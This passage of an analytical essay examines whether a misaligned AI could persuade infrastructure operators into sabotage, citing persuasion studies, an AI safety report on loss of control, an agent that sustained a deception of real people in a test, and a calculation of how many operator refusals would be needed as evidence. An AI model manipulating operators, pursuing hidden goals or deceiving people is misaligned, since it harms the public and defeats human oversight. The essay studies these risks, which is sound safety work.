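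McKenna is writing about public debate, where influence depends on reaching millions of people. An attacker targeting one plant has much less use for that scale. But scale could matter for infrastructure if hundreds of plants used the same assistant. A fault or hidden goal in the shared model could lead operators at all of them to make the same mistake in the same week, whereas a human adviser who gives bad advice misleads one control room. Help from a neighbouring company would also be less useful if its staff relied on the same tool.

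### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The assessment by Bengio and colleagues, which more than 100 experts helped produce, is more cautious than Linch's. Bengio and colleagues write that in experiments AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts, but that real-world evidence is limited. They write that AI could become more persuasive as models improve and people depend on them more, but that there is little evidence about how large these effects would be. Some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of reaching people and the difficulty of changing their minds will limit the effects.

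The assessment dates from February 2026, before Hackenburg and colleagues published the results of their contest with champion debaters, so it probably understates how well AI persuades people in typed conversation. It also concluded that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, partly because they could not yet work alone for long. AI agents have improved quickly since then, and in July one kept up a deception of real people during a test. This makes the assessment less reassuring about what AI can do alone, but it adds little evidence about whether operators would comply.

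Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Better measurements of persuasion would settle only a small part of the disagreement.

### The opposite mistake

The political experiments also tell us too little about operators to conclude that they are safe. Researchers have no record of an AI talking an operator into sabotage or of an operator refusing, because ethics committees would not allow the test.

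A simple calculation shows how many refusals it would take to be confident. Suppose that an AI tries n randomly chosen operators and all of them refuse. The highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 5%

| Operators who all refused | The true success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
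| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single refusal, such as the software maintainer's, is therefore very weak evidence that an AI couldn't persuade other operators. In the invented example of 200 operators, even a 0.1% chance of persuading each one gave the AI an 18% chance of persuading at least one if nobody reported it. A company would need thousands of refusals to rule out a rate that low.

Hofling's experiment with nurses suggests that we can't rely on operators' confidence that they would refuse. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* says that most participants in exercises that act out a future with very capable AI underestimate how persuasive it would be. This is the impression of one person who has run such exercises, and the participants are guessing about systems that don't exist yet.

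Companies could get better evidence on the less extreme cases. Many operators already train on simulators, where a wrong action harms nobody. Researchers could use simulators to measure how often experienced staff act on false advice, and whether a second person or an independent instrument stops them. A simulator could not show whether an operator would knowingly black out a real city, because she would know the simulated city was not real.
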